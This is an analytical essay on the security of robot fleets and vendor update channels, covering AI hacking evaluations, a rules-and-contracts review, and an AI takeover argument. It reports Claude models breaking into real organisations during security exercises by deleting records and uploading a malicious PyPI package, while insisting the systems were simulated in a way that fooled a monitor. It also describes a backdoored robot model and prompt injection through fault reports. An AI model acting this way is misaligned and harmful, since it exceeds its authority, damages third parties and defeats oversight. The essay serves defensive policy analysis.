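Most of the checks are designed to stop an intruder who lacks some of the permissions needed to command the fleet. An AI system that runs the fleet already has those permissions, so little except the local limits restrains it.

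People can also cause harm by misusing the AI system. In its safety plans for the model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI distinguishes malicious use of the model from unauthorised action by the model itself. Someone who stole the password to a vendor's AI fleet operator would have all of that operator's authority. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target the credentials, cloud services and update channels that control robots. An AI fleet operator would use all three.

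### Alias Robotics' agent on a G1

In 2025 Alias Robotics tested whether an AI agent could attack a vendor from inside one of the vendor's robots. It ran the agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out security tests, on the processor of a Unitree G1.

Mayoral-Vilches describes the work in four phases. The agent first listed the robot's outside connections and the programs that had opened them. It then looked for weaknesses and found that any program on the robot could read the private key the G1 uses to identify itself to Unitree's broker. Next it tried to connect to two of Unitree's servers, but the broker refused an anonymous login and the server for the robot's chat program dropped the connection. Finally, the agent listed possible attacks, including one that would use altered update packages.

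Logging in with the robot's own key would have been the most informative step. The full report records the start of such an attempt but gives no result. In the shorter paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say they prepared the login but did not go through with it for ethical reasons, so the agent never got into Unitree's cloud. Even a successful login would have proved little, because the broker is supposed to accept a G1's key. To show more, the agent would have had to request another robot's data, as in the test with two robots.

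The agent also didn't test the weakness it listed in Unitree's updates. The following February, Makris found that Unitree's packages relied on a checksum and shared-key encryption, which supports that part of the list.

Mayoral-Vilches concludes that humanoids are "pre-positioned cyber weapons awaiting activation" and that only defensive AI can protect against them. Alias Robotics develops this kind of AI, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The test supports the much weaker conclusion that an AI agent with access to a robot could map the vendor's services and find a usable credential by itself. A simple rule against anonymous logins stopped the agent, as it would have stopped a person. IEEE Spectrum reports that the researchers aimed to make robotics companies take security seriously.

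### What newer models can break into

AI models have become much better at hacking since that test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this with simulated company networks. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes a harder network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

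GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. These results suggest that its true success rate on that network, under those conditions, is at least 78 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

The conditions favoured the attacker because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up mistake gave the model a head start. A vendor with alert staff might notice an intruder during those five hours. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre still warned that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

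*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes a set of challenges that require finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the Hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. On a separate test of complete attacks, in which the model must plan, adapt and recover from its own failures, the average success rate rose from 27 per cent for Sol to 59 per cent for Astra.

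An intruder would have needed much less skill against some of the robot vendors described earlier. At DJI, SharkNinja and Pudu, one valid credential was enough to reach other people's robots, and Azdoufal found the DJI fault with the help of an AI coding tool. An attacker could also try many vendors and might need only one success. If each attempt cost $500, ten times the cost of the fastest run on AISI's network, attacking a hundred vendors would cost $50,000.

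Safeguards on public models make this harder, but an attacker can remove them from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. It warned that this finding didn't show whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps in ability. If the gap stays the same, attackers could have a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra, without working safeguards, within a year.

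Vendors can use the same models to find their own flaws first, but this protects nobody until they fix them. In November, Geller (2026) reported on one such search, of internet-connected devices, in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*.

An AI system that takes over a vendor's servers can send any live order those servers can send, but it can't copy a signing key from a device that isn't connected to any network. It would have to deceive or recruit the people who hold the key.

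### Models that attacked real organisations

AISI and Irregular told the models to attack. It's a separate question whether a model would enter a real vendor's systems without permission. In September 2026, Anthropic published its analysis of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. It had already described three of them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

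All four happened during security exercises in which the model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the exercises and left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's public products.

Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target, which had a similar name, and then downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the Python software index PyPI. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

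The PyPI incident matters most for robots. Many developers use public packages in their software, and a robot vendor's build computer could install a malicious one as those fifteen systems did. If the vendor's staff didn't notice, they would sign the result as a normal update.

Anthropic found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they were willing to cause harm to finish a task. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic later replayed parts of the incident, the model stopped only when given unambiguous proof that the systems were real. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, it took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models.

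Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated with other AI agents, tried to hide what they did or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. Anthropic was assessing its own products, but it has given METR, an independent testing group, access to investigate.

AISI had a similar incident in its own tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. In September, AISI added that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models.

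These incidents are evidence of recklessness, not of a model trying to gain power. But recklessness could be enough to cause an accident with robots. Suppose an AI system has to clear a blocked loading bay and can move every robot in the warehouse. If it explains away a sensor reading that suggests someone is standing there, it could injure that person without meaning to.

### When AI writes and releases the updates

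At leading AI companies, AI now writes most of the code. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. The company estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. These figures measure different things, but together they suggest that AI can write nearly all of a company's software while people still direct most of the work.

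Robot makers have published much less about how they use AI to write, test or release software, so the assessor has to ask the vendor. Whether an AI system can get a change onto the robots without a person's approval matters more than how much of the code AI writes. The vendor should name the people who can approve a change, sign it and start the release, and say whether any AI system can use their accounts.

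A vendor can automate some of this work without giving up control of the software. Under Uptane, for example, an AI system could choose which update each robot gets while people keep the offline keys, so the system couldn't add software of its own.

Human approval becomes a formality if reviewers have too much code to read. Suppose a careful reviewer can examine 200 lines an hour and an AI system writes 20,000 lines a day. Reviewing each day's code would take 100 hours, which is a full day's work for 13 people. A vendor with two reviewers would have to release less, read only the riskiest parts or let another AI system do most of the reviewing.

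Anthropic's investigation found that one of its experimental monitors, which read the models' reasoning to look for sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. An AI reviewer at a robot vendor should therefore examine the change itself and its effects on test robots before it sees the writer's explanation.

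An outsider may also be able to influence an AI system that reads customer messages. A fault report could contain hidden instructions, much as one spoken sentence made the G1's language model run system commands. The attacker gains little if the AI system reading the reports can only sort them, but if it can also write and release a repair, the outsider's text could change the software on every robot.

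### When a cloud model decides what the robots do

Walking robots keep their balance with software on board, but a model in the cloud can still determine where they go and what they do. The G1 is divided roughly this way, with motion control running on the robot and a chat program that connects to a remote server. Someone who controlled that server could probably change what the robot says, and might be able to request any action the chat program can start.

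Some systems have relied more heavily on the cloud. When Google DeepMind introduced its Gemini Robotics model in March 2025, the main part of the model ran in the cloud, and a smaller part on the robot turned the output into movements. The company demonstrated it on Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik, and three months later released a version that runs entirely on the robot. Figure, another humanoid maker, had announced in February 2025 that its Helix model ran entirely on board. Disconnecting a robot stops a cloud model from controlling it, but it doesn't stop a harmful model the vendor has already installed.

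An October 2026 case shows how easily someone can change a robot whose conversation comes from a server. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* summarises The Verge's investigation of Eiliko, a talking robot toy. Azdoufal, who had earlier gained access to thousands of DJI vacuums, could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 active toys. The data included more than 31,000 profiles of children.

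A Verge reporter bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes. The toy said "your secrets are safe with me", but Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes of the conversation.

Azdoufal then altered the toy's memory and the way its language model responded. The toy addressed the reporter by the wrong name, made up a fatal car crash involving the reporter's parents and argued that the Earth is flat. Some safeguards still worked. It advised against getting into a stranger's car, for example, and avoided a question about vaccines and autism. In a later test, after the reporter had reconnected the toy to the internet, it gave sexually explicit and coercive commands.

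TechSpot's headline describes the entire fleet as open to takeover. Azdoufal had read data from about 68,000 toys, changed one, and said an attacker could change all of them at the same time. That is plausible if the service applies the same permissions to every toy, but nobody has demonstrated it. If the toys share one set of instructions, a single edit would change them all, but if each toy has its own record, a program making 100 changes a second would need about 11 minutes.

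Azdoufal could change the toy's behaviour by changing information that its language model used. If a humanoid's cloud model worked in the same way, an intruder could redirect the robot without changing its firmware, so the robot's signature check would never be triggered. An assessor who compared the robot's files from before and after the intrusion would find no difference.

The model itself can also contain a hidden change. Computer scientists planted a backdoor in a robot's AI model and triggered it with a code word (DeGeurin, 2026, *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*). A vendor might test such a model for months without using that word. If the model ran in the cloud, whoever controlled the server could add the word to every robot's input at the same moment. The experiment doesn't show that anyone could get such a model past a vendor's staff.

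If several vendors rented the same cloud model from one AI company, a fault or backdoor in it could affect all their fleets, even if the vendors had separate brokers, credentials and signing keys.

### The takeover argument

Some researchers worry that AI systems could permanently take control of the world from people, which they call an AI takeover. Robots aren't essential to this idea, but they would give an AI system a way to act physically. A takeover through commercial robots requires five things to be true:

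1. An AI system gains control of one or more large vendor channels.
2. It uses this control to seize power, on its own initiative or because someone directs it to.
3. Most of the robots carry out its orders before anyone closes the channels.
4. The robots can do enough, for long enough, to overcome the people who resist.
5. Governments, companies and other AI systems fail to reverse the result.

If each of the five premises had a 50 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be about 3 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it would be about 33 per cent. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, used this method to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent. The paper's argument is broader than this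 one and doesn't depend on robots.

This method can understate the danger if the assessor treats the premises as independent. An AI system skilled enough to capture several well-defended vendors would probably also be good at delaying their response, so the third premise is more likely if the first is true.

The evidence for the first premise is fairly strong for a single, poorly protected vendor and much weaker for several large ones. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that companies would simply hand over such control. They argue that an AI system would have to prove reliable in less important work before anyone trusted it with serious decisions. That is reassuring about careful companies, but some robot vendors may not be that careful. Yarbo, for example, gave thousands of bladed machines the same root password.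 A system can also work well for months and still behave badly in a situation that its tests didn't include.

The evidence on the second premise is mixed. Anthropic found no wider goals in its four incidents, which counts against the idea that current models seek power. But the incidents involved single models on narrow tasks, so they are weak evidence about a more capable system that runs a company's operations for years. A person who wanted power could also give such a system that goal.

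An AI system could cause serious harm without a takeover. One reckless order to 40,000 robots could injure many people, even if the system had no goals of its own and the vendor regained control within the hour. This case is more useful for an insurer or a hospital to estimate than a takeover, because it depends mainly on the first and third premises and on how much harm each robot can do in a few minutes.

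### Objections and replies

Commercial humanoids are still too few and too weak to overpower a society. AgiBot shipped 8,600 in the first half of 2026, about one for every 950,000 people in the world. Fortune's *Home robots* describes a $20,000 humanoid that still needs help to do household chores. It also reports that Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who co-founded the vacuum maker iRobot, called Elon Musk's vision of humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

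This objection to the fourth premise is a good one today, but it will weaken more than the others as fleets grow. IDC expects annual shipments of humanoids to reach 750,000 by 2030. If they do, then stay at that level, and each robot lasts five years, 3.75 million humanoids will be in use, or one for every 2,200 people. A vendor with 35 per cent of them would have about 1.3 million. Robots are also unevenly spread, so they could outnumber the staff of a warehouse long before they mattered to a whole country. Some robots are already powerful. A two-tonne robotaxi moving at 10 metres per second has 100,000 joules of kinetic energy, more than 400 times as much as Sabouri's running robot dog.

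Short battery life limits how long an attack can last. Suppose a humanoid can walk for two hours on a full charge, and the robots' charge levels are spread evenly between empty and full when the order arrives. Half of them stop within an hour and all within two. But if they can recharge themselves in two hours, about half the fleet can be active at any time for as long as the chargers have power. Adding more robots doesn't change these proportions. Battery life becomes less of a limit as vendors introduce automatic charging and battery swapping, and it never limited spying.

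The variety of makes is better protection against a takeover than against a single disaster. Suppose ten vendors each have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their fleet in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does is 65 per cent, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. Those odds no longer hold if the vendors share a cloud model, a widely used software package or a hosting company. An AI system could also attack all ten at once by running more copies of itself. This objection will weaken if a few vendors or model suppliers come to dominate the market, and it could grow stronger if many independent ones survive.

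Owners can also switch their robots off. Cutting the internet connection is quick but doesn't stop altered software, so someone may have to switch off each robot by hand. In a hypothetical warehouse with 300 robots and six people on duty, each person would have to stop 50 robots. At 30 seconds per robot, that would take 25 minutes if the robots stood still and the buttons worked.

This protection therefore weakens as each worker looks after more robots and as businesses come to depend on them. A café can manage without its serving robot for a day, but a hospital that moves its medicines by robot may hesitate to stop all its robots over one strange report. The vendor's staff might hesitate for the same reason, and the delay would give the AI system more time to reach the rest of the fleet.

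The hardest objection to answer is that a hostile AI system could do more harm without robots. AISI's tests involved ordinary company networks, and an intruder in the network of a bank or power company might cause far more damage than one who controlled every robot vacuum in the world. Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that a large population of AI systems could defeat humanity even if it began without bodies, for example by recruiting human allies. If Karnofsky is right, securing robots would not prevent a takeover.

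Robots could still help an AI system keep control once it had it. The system would need electricity, working computers and spare parts, and as long as people provide these, they can refuse. Robots that could repair power lines and replace processors would remove much of that bargaining power. This objection, too, would therefore weaken as fleets became larger and more capable, although robots that need help unloading a dishwasher are far from able to run a power station.

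## Choosing laws and purchasing rules

Owners can test a robot and restrict its connections, but they have little influence over what happens inside the vendor. Governments have tried to reduce the risk from vendors in two ways. The United States now keeps most new foreign-made mobile robots off its market. The European Union sets security requirements for every vendor that sells in the EU, wherever it is based.

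### How the US responded to the Unitree disclosures

About six weeks after researchers published the Go1's hidden tunnel, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) wrote to the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), asking them to examine Unitree. The committee stressed the company's ties to China's military.

On July 28, 2026, the FCC added all "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List (FCC, 2026). Equipment on the list can't get the FCC authorisation that most electronic devices need before anyone can import or sell them in the US. The FCC cited a government finding that hostile actors could use the devices to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the evidence included the Go1's tunnel,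 the UniPwn attack and a flaw that exposed thousands of household robots, apparently the one Azdoufal found at DJI.

The ban covers ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), navigate with sensors and have a network connection. Vacuums and mowers count, but cars, medical devices and fixed factory arms don't. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that a robot counts as foreign unless its maker builds it in the US and American parts make up more than 65 per cent of its component costs (75 per cent in 2029). A Swedish robot therefore needs an exemption, as a Chinese one does. Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026) reports that the Pentagon granted the first exemptions in September, for four mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna.

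The ban applies only to new models. An FCC fact sheet (2026) confirmed that owners can keep their robots and that shops can still import and sell models the agency had already authorised. Unitree has told investors that these models include its main products, according to *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's Global Times. Some of the fleets whose flaws prompted the ban can therefore keep growing.

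Vendors can also keep updating these robots. The listing would have blocked even security patches, so the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) suspended that restriction until at least January 1, 2029. The waiver was sensible because owners need the patches, but it leaves vendors able to rewrite the robots' software. Minor changes generally don't require a filing with the FCC.

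Congress has moved more slowly, and its bills are mostly narrower.

| Measure | Effect | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| FCC Covered List entry | Keeps new foreign-made mobile robots off the US market | In force since July 28, 2026 |
| Section 163 of the House defence bill | Stops the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries | The House passed it on July 22, 2026; the bill wasn't final in early December |
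| American Security Robotics Act | Stops federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots from "foreign entities of concern" | Introduced in March 2026 |
| H.R. 9129 | Makes security agencies review adversaries' humanoids and four-legged robots for the Covered List | Introduced in 2026 |
| Humanoid ROBOT Act | Stops federal agencies and their contractors from using adversaries' humanoids | Introduced in November 2025 |

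Section 163 may change little because the Pentagon already faces other purchasing restrictions, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the House-passed defence bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. On December 3, Congress was still weighing additions, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (Washington Sun, December 2026).

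According to ChatAI's *The American Security Robotics Act*, the act would let some agencies buy a banned robot modified so that it couldn't transfer data to foreign entities. The modification would limit spying, but the robot may still accept commands from abroad.

### The case for excluding vendors by country

An inspector can confirm that only the vendor can sign a robot's updates, but can't predict what the vendor's government will later order it to sign. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work.

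Western governments make such demands too. In 2016 the FBI got a court order requiring Apple to write software that would weaken the lock on one iPhone. Apple fought the order publicly, and the FBI dropped the case after getting into the phone another way. A Chinese vendor would probably find it much harder to resist its government publicly, and a foreign customer might never hear of the order. This risk is a good reason for a police force or military base to exclude such a vendor, even if its robots pass every technical test.

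Supporters also want to act early, because removing a few thousand robots is much easier than removing a million that hospitals and warehouses depend on. FAI's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* argues that the US acted before foreign robots became as embedded in homes and factories as foreign equipment once was in telephone networks.

The policy has support in both US parties. The Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Chuck Schumer sponsor the American Security Robotics Act in the Senate. FDD, a Washington think tank, calls the bill a strong potential first step in *As Chinese Robotics Industry Surges, Senate Considers Limited Federal Procurement Ban* (2026). John Moolenaar, who sponsors H.R. 9129, also makes an economic argument. Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* quotes him accusing Chinese companies of using subsidies to flood the market.

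### What exclusion costs and what it misses

American buyers have few alternatives to Chinese robots, at least for humanoids. PBS's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* cites estimates that Unitree and AgiBot each shipped more than 5,000 of the roughly 15,000 sold worldwide in 2025, while US makers such as Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred at most. American robots may also stay expensive. Fox News' opinion piece *Could the next Chinese threat walk into your kitchen* supports limits but warns that industry can't yet replace Chinese parts such as motors and magnets at a competitive cost.

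A buyer who chooses an authorised Chinese model also risks losing support for it later. DJI's drones joined the Covered List in December 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds*, DJI disclosed in a court filing that the FCC had revoked authorisations for 14 existing products and blocked 25 planned launches.

Researchers could lose access to new foreign robots. K&L Gates reports that the FCC has proposed cutting the number importers may bring in for research and development from 4,000 to 40. Forty would be plenty for looking for security flaws, since most of those disclosed so far were found with only one or two robots, but too few for a company that wanted to train a control model on hundreds. Laboratories can still buy authorised models, so the loss of access will matter more as these become outdated.

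IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block* reports that some critics suspect the main aim is "market protectionism". The conditions for an exemption give them some support, because applicants must submit a plan for moving production to the US, with figures for hiring, factory space and investment. Carrying out that plan would not prevent a vendor from using the same password for all its robots.

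The ban also doesn't address flaws in American products. SharkNinja, whose certificate flaw probably exposed more robots than any other flaw in these disclosures, is based in Massachusetts. Ghost Robotics, whose Vision 60 has an open control page, is also American. If SharkNinja built the same vacuums in the United States from American parts, the ban wouldn't apply to them.

Counting the cost of parts is an especially poor way to judge a vendor channel. Sidley points out that the test does not cover where a company designs its robots. A robot assembled in Texas could meet the 65 per cent threshold while running software written in China and taking updates from a server there. The Pentagon asks about the origin of the design and software only when a vendor needs an exemption.

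The Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles is a better model. It restricts car software and connectivity hardware from suppliers with certain links to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027 for software and 2030 for hardware. A similar rule for robots would target the companies that write the software and run the servers, and it would spare Husqvarna. It would also give buyers time to find other suppliers.

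A rule based on ownership needs regular checks, though. When the American vacuum maker iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, it agreed to a takeover by Picea, its Chinese manufacturer. A buyer who had chosen a Roomba because its vendor was American could end up with the same robot under a Chinese-owned vendor.

### What the EU requires of every vendor

The alternative is to set the same security requirements for every vendor. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued for such government standards in *Click Here to Kill Everybody* (2018), because buyers can't judge the security of connected devices and makers have little reason to pay for it. The EU adopted this approach in its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which covers most products that contain software and connect to a network. The nearest US equivalent, the Cyber Trust Mark, is a voluntary label that the FCC is still preparing.

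The Act also covers the vendor's own cloud services if the product needs them for one of its functions. A missing ownership check on such a server therefore counts as a fault in the robot, even if the software on the robot has no flaws.

Vendors must provide free security updates for a support period of at least five years, unless the product has a shorter expected life. Where automatic updates suit the product, vendors must switch them on by default but let the user opt out or postpone them. If technically feasible, they must also separate security fixes from new features, so an owner can accept one without the other. The product must protect its programs, settings and commands from changes that the user hasn't authorised. Yarbo's updates reset passwords that owners had changed, which would be hard to defend under that requirement.

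A vendor that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw has 24 hours to warn the authorities and 72 hours to provide details. The vendor must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These duties have applied since September 11, 2026, including to products already on the market. They wouldn't cover a flaw that only a well-meaning researcher had used. For such flaws, the Act requires vendors to provide a fix without delay and to publish a contact address, which would have helped BobDaHacker reach Pudu.

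Most of the other requirements apply from December 11, 2027. Robots sold before then don't have to meet them unless someone substantially modifies the product later. Most robot vendors will be able to assess their own compliance, so the EU's CE mark doesn't prove that a robot was independently tested. Breaking the main requirements can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

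The EU's Machinery Regulation deals more with preventing injuries. It applies from January 20, 2027 (first published as January 14), and covers factory robots and mowers but generally not household vacuums. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" to create a hazard. Makers must protect safety-critical software from corruption, and the machine must record changes to that software. The record of each new version must remain available for five years.

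Neither law ensures that a vendor can't misuse its channel. The Machinery Regulation's wording covers outsiders, not a vendor acting on its own robots. Neither law requires a speed or force limit that the vendor's own updates can't remove, and a maker could reasonably argue that a signed update is a legitimate change.

### What carmakers have to show

Carmakers face closer supervision under two United Nations regulations. In the EU, these have applied to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

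Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to manage cyber risk from design until long after sale. An approval authority inspects the company's procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The carmaker must then show how it has dealt with the threats to each type of vehicle, monitor for attacks and report at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes tampering with over-the-air updates and staff abusing their access to company servers.

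Regulation 156 requires carmakers to protect software updates from tampering, record which software each type of vehicle uses and check whether an update affects anything the authority approved. They must also tell the owner about updates and make sure the vehicle stays safe if an installation fails.

No equivalent covers commercial robots. The Cyber Resilience Act has similar technical requirements, but no authority has to inspect a typical robot vendor's release process before the first sale. The US doesn't apply the UN regulations, so they don't cover Waymo's or Tesla's robotaxis there either.

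### Three events that could turn a channel against its owners

The rules protect against different threats, such as someone stealing a vendor's signing key, a government ordering the vendor to send a harmful update, or an AI system misusing its authority to release one.

| Rule | Stolen key | Government order | AI misuses release authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on new foreign-made robots | Does nothing for robots already sold or made in the US | Keeps out many new models that a foreign government could reach | No protection |
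| Connected-vehicle rule, if extended to robots | No direct protection | Excludes suppliers linked to named countries | No protection |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Requires secure updates and fast reports of attacks | Owners can opt out of automatic updates | Owners can opt out of automatic updates |
| Machinery Regulation | Safety functions must withstand foreseeable attacks | Provides a record of changes | Provides a record of changes |
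| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | The carmaker must prepare for it | No specific protection | An authority inspects the release process |

Exclusion is the only approach that directly addresses a foreign government's order, but it helps very little against a stolen key. Design duties work much better against key theft. An owner's right to opt out helps in all three cases if the robot enforces the choice, although few owners will know before installing an update that it is harmful.

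The UN regulations come closest to covering the AI system. A carmaker that let an AI system release updates would have to include it in the procedures that the authority inspects, and the inspector could ask who can stop it. But neither regulation mentions AI in this role, and the listed threat of staff abusing their access may not cover software that does the same. The US ban's definition of a robot includes the AI model that controls it, whether on board or in the cloud, but whether the ban applies depends only on where the company builds the robot and buys its parts.

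The EU's AI Act requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks from them. But such a company may not know that a robot vendor has given its model the power to release updates.

Lawmakers could fill the gap by requiring two named people to approve every fleet-wide release, using devices that no AI system can operate. This would delay some urgent fixes, and the two people might approve code they don't understand. A required local limit would be a useful second protection.

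### Terms a buyer can demand

Buyers can already ask for stronger protection in the purchase contract. A hospital group ordering 500 robots has a good chance of getting it, while someone buying a single robot vacuum can only choose among the products on sale. The costs below are illustrations, not market prices.

The contract term that takes the least work is a complete list of connections. The vendor supplies the list, which an assessor would otherwise have to piece together, and agrees to revise it before every update. The buyer may block any connection not on the list without losing the warranty. The vendor's developers should already know most of the connections, so the main work is checking the list. If a check takes two working days and the vendor releases six updates a year, the buyer needs 12 working days a year, whether it owns five robots or 500.

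The contract should require the robot itself to refuse a remote session until the buyer's staff approve it. This can delay repairs. If a robot breaks down at 2 a.m. and nobody can approve a remote repair until 8, it stands idle for six hours. The buyer can pay someone to be on call, or approve a two-hour window for that robot. Permanent approval for the whole fleet would be cheaper still, but it would allow remote sessions on every robot without the buyer's staff approving each one.

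Buyer approval of updates is more demanding. A button in the vendor's app isn't enough if the vendor's server can override it. In a stronger version, the robot installs only files that both the vendor and the buyer have signed, which a system like Uptane could support through an additional repository. The buyer needs a test robot and trained staff, and the vendor has to support several versions of its software at once. Approval also delays security fixes, so the buyer might promise to decide on each one within three days. If a hundred customers decide separately, a single bad release is much less likely to reach the whole fleet before someone notices.

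The contract should also require a local stop that no update can disable, and a wiring diagram so the buyer's engineer can check it. A hardware stop adds parts and safety testing to each model, especially models with legs. Adding one after delivery could mean redesigning the power system and repeating the safety assessment, so the buyer should settle this before ordering.

An outside audit should cover the vendor's servers and release process as well as the robot, and should identify every person and AI system that can approve, sign or send an update. If the audit takes 20 days at $2,000 a day, it costs $40,000, which is $200 per robot for a fleet of 200 but $8,000 per robot for a fleet of five. Small buyers can share the cost or accept a recent report written for someone else, if it covers the same software version. The contract should set a deadline for the vendor to fix the problems the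 auditor finds.

The last term covers the vendor's failure or sale. When the German company Vorwerk closed its robot vacuum maker Neato in 2023, it promised to keep the cloud service running for at least five years. It began shutting the service down in 2025, so owners could still start their vacuums by hand but could no longer control them from the app. The Cyber Resilience Act will require a vendor that is closing to warn its users, but it won't require the vendor to keep their robots working.

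A buyer can ask for a mode that works without the vendor's cloud. The buyer can also ask for a third party to hold the source code and build instructions and release them if the vendor fails. The third party charges a fee, and the buyer needs engineers who can use the material. Storing the signing key with the third party would create another place to steal it from. A safer option would be for the vendor to prepare, in advance, a final update that lets each owner install their own key. A bankrupt company may have nobody left to write that update, so the buyer should see it work on a test robot before making the last payment.
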